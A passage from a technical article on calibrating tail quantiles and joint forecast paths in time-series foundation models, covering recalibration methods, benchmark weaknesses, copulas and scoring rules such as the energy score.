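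Recalibrating the tail works best when the fit includes past coverage at tail levels. Averaged over these four models, the error at the 1% level was 7.7 points before recalibration and 1.9 after an isotonic fit that included the outer levels. When the isotonic fit used only the levels from 10% to 90%, the error rose to 10.3 points because the method gave the 1% quantile the same label as the 10% quantile. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve and extends it outwards, reduced the error to 3.9 points.

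TailDART might seem a natural source of better evidence. It has only 2.68 million parameters, and its head outputs either a Student-t or Johnson's S_U distribution. The latter transforms a standard Gaussian variable Z into

ξ + λ sinh((Z − γ)/δ),

where ξ sets the location, λ the scale, γ the skewness and δ the weight of the tails. Because sinh grows exponentially, the tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, though lighter than a power law.

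Chiang and Cambria tested the S_U version on 73 financial series, including currencies, shares, interest rates and cryptocurrencies. However, they scored only the median of each forecast distribution, so they report no quantile coverage, VaR test or CRPS. They describe the model as resilient in volatile markets because its squared error on daily cryptocurrency returns was lower than Lag-Llama's. That error depends on where the forecast is centred, so a model with tails of any shape could have achieved the same result.

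The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. They compare each model's absolute error with that of a forecast that repeats the last return, a weak benchmark for returns. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting zero would score about 0.71 for independent Gaussian returns with a long history. On daily data TailDART scored 0.86, Lag-Llama 0.85 and Sundial 0.80, although the short histories in some of the tests would also raise the score of a zero forecast. Sundial had the best score of the three but greatly understated its uncertainty, so forecasting the centre well does not guarantee good calibration.

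The same benchmark could be used to test the tails properly. It has 66,088 daily forecasts, so about 660 returns should fall below a correct 1% quantile. Far fewer of these cases are independent, because the assets are related and the same returns are used repeatedly, but there are probably enough to detect an exceedance rate of 2% or 3%.

### Quantiles for single dates or whole paths

With its new output head, Toto 2.0 also no longer produces joint paths. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list tasks for which separate distributions for each date are enough, such as raising an alarm when a furnace leaves its expected temperature range at a given minute. Forecasting expected total demand over a holiday week doesn't require paths either, because it is the sum of the expected demand for each day.

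The 95% quantile of that week's demand does need them, like the two-day return in the opening section, and so does a band meant to contain the whole path. If each of seven daily 95% intervals is perfectly calibrated, all seven contain their outcomes with probability 95% when the days move together perfectly and 70% when they are independent.

Forecasts of when a series first crosses a limit, or how long it stays beyond it, depend even more on the paths. Suppose pollution has a 20% chance of exceeding the legal limit on any day. If days are independent, the chance that it exceeds the limit on three given days in a row is 0.8%. If a day above the limit has a 70% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 9.8%, even though the daily quantiles are the same.

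A forecaster can add dependence between days afterwards with a copula, a joint distribution for the quantile levels at which the outcomes fall. To generate one path, the forecaster draws correlated levels, such as 80%, 85% and 70% for three successive days, and looks up each day's quantile at its level. The correlations have to come from past data or judgement. If the model gives only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, the forecaster also has to assume a shape for the tails. Drawing only between the 10% and 90% quantiles of a Gaussian would make the standard deviation of each day's draws a third too small.

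Models that forecast a limited number of steps at once must use their own forecasts as input to reach longer horizons. The simplest method is to add the median forecast to the history, but this treats the forecast as if it had already come true. Adler and colleagues tested two alternatives on forecasts 256 steps ahead. One continued separately from each of the nine quantiles and combined the 81 resulting quantiles into nine. The other drew 100 random paths. The random paths were better calibrated, though every model that used its own forecasts as input was overconfident. TiRex and YingLong, which can cover the whole horizon without doing so, tended to be better calibrated.

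The CRPS, computed separately for each date, cannot detect errors in the dependence between dates. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend the energy score, which applies the sample formula for the CRPS to whole paths, measuring the distance between them across all dates. A model with a good CRPS but a poor energy score probably has the right distribution for each date but the wrong dependence between dates.

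Chronos-T5 and Sundial generate paths as part of their normal output, but they had the worst calibration in the calibration study. A user who needs both paths and good calibration can combine two forecasts using ensemble copula coupling. For each date, the user ranks the values in the generated paths and replaces each one with the value of the same rank from a better-calibrated distribution. A path with the third-highest value on Monday and the highest on Tuesday keeps those ranks but gets new values. The method corrects the spread on each date, but any error in how the original paths link the dates remains.
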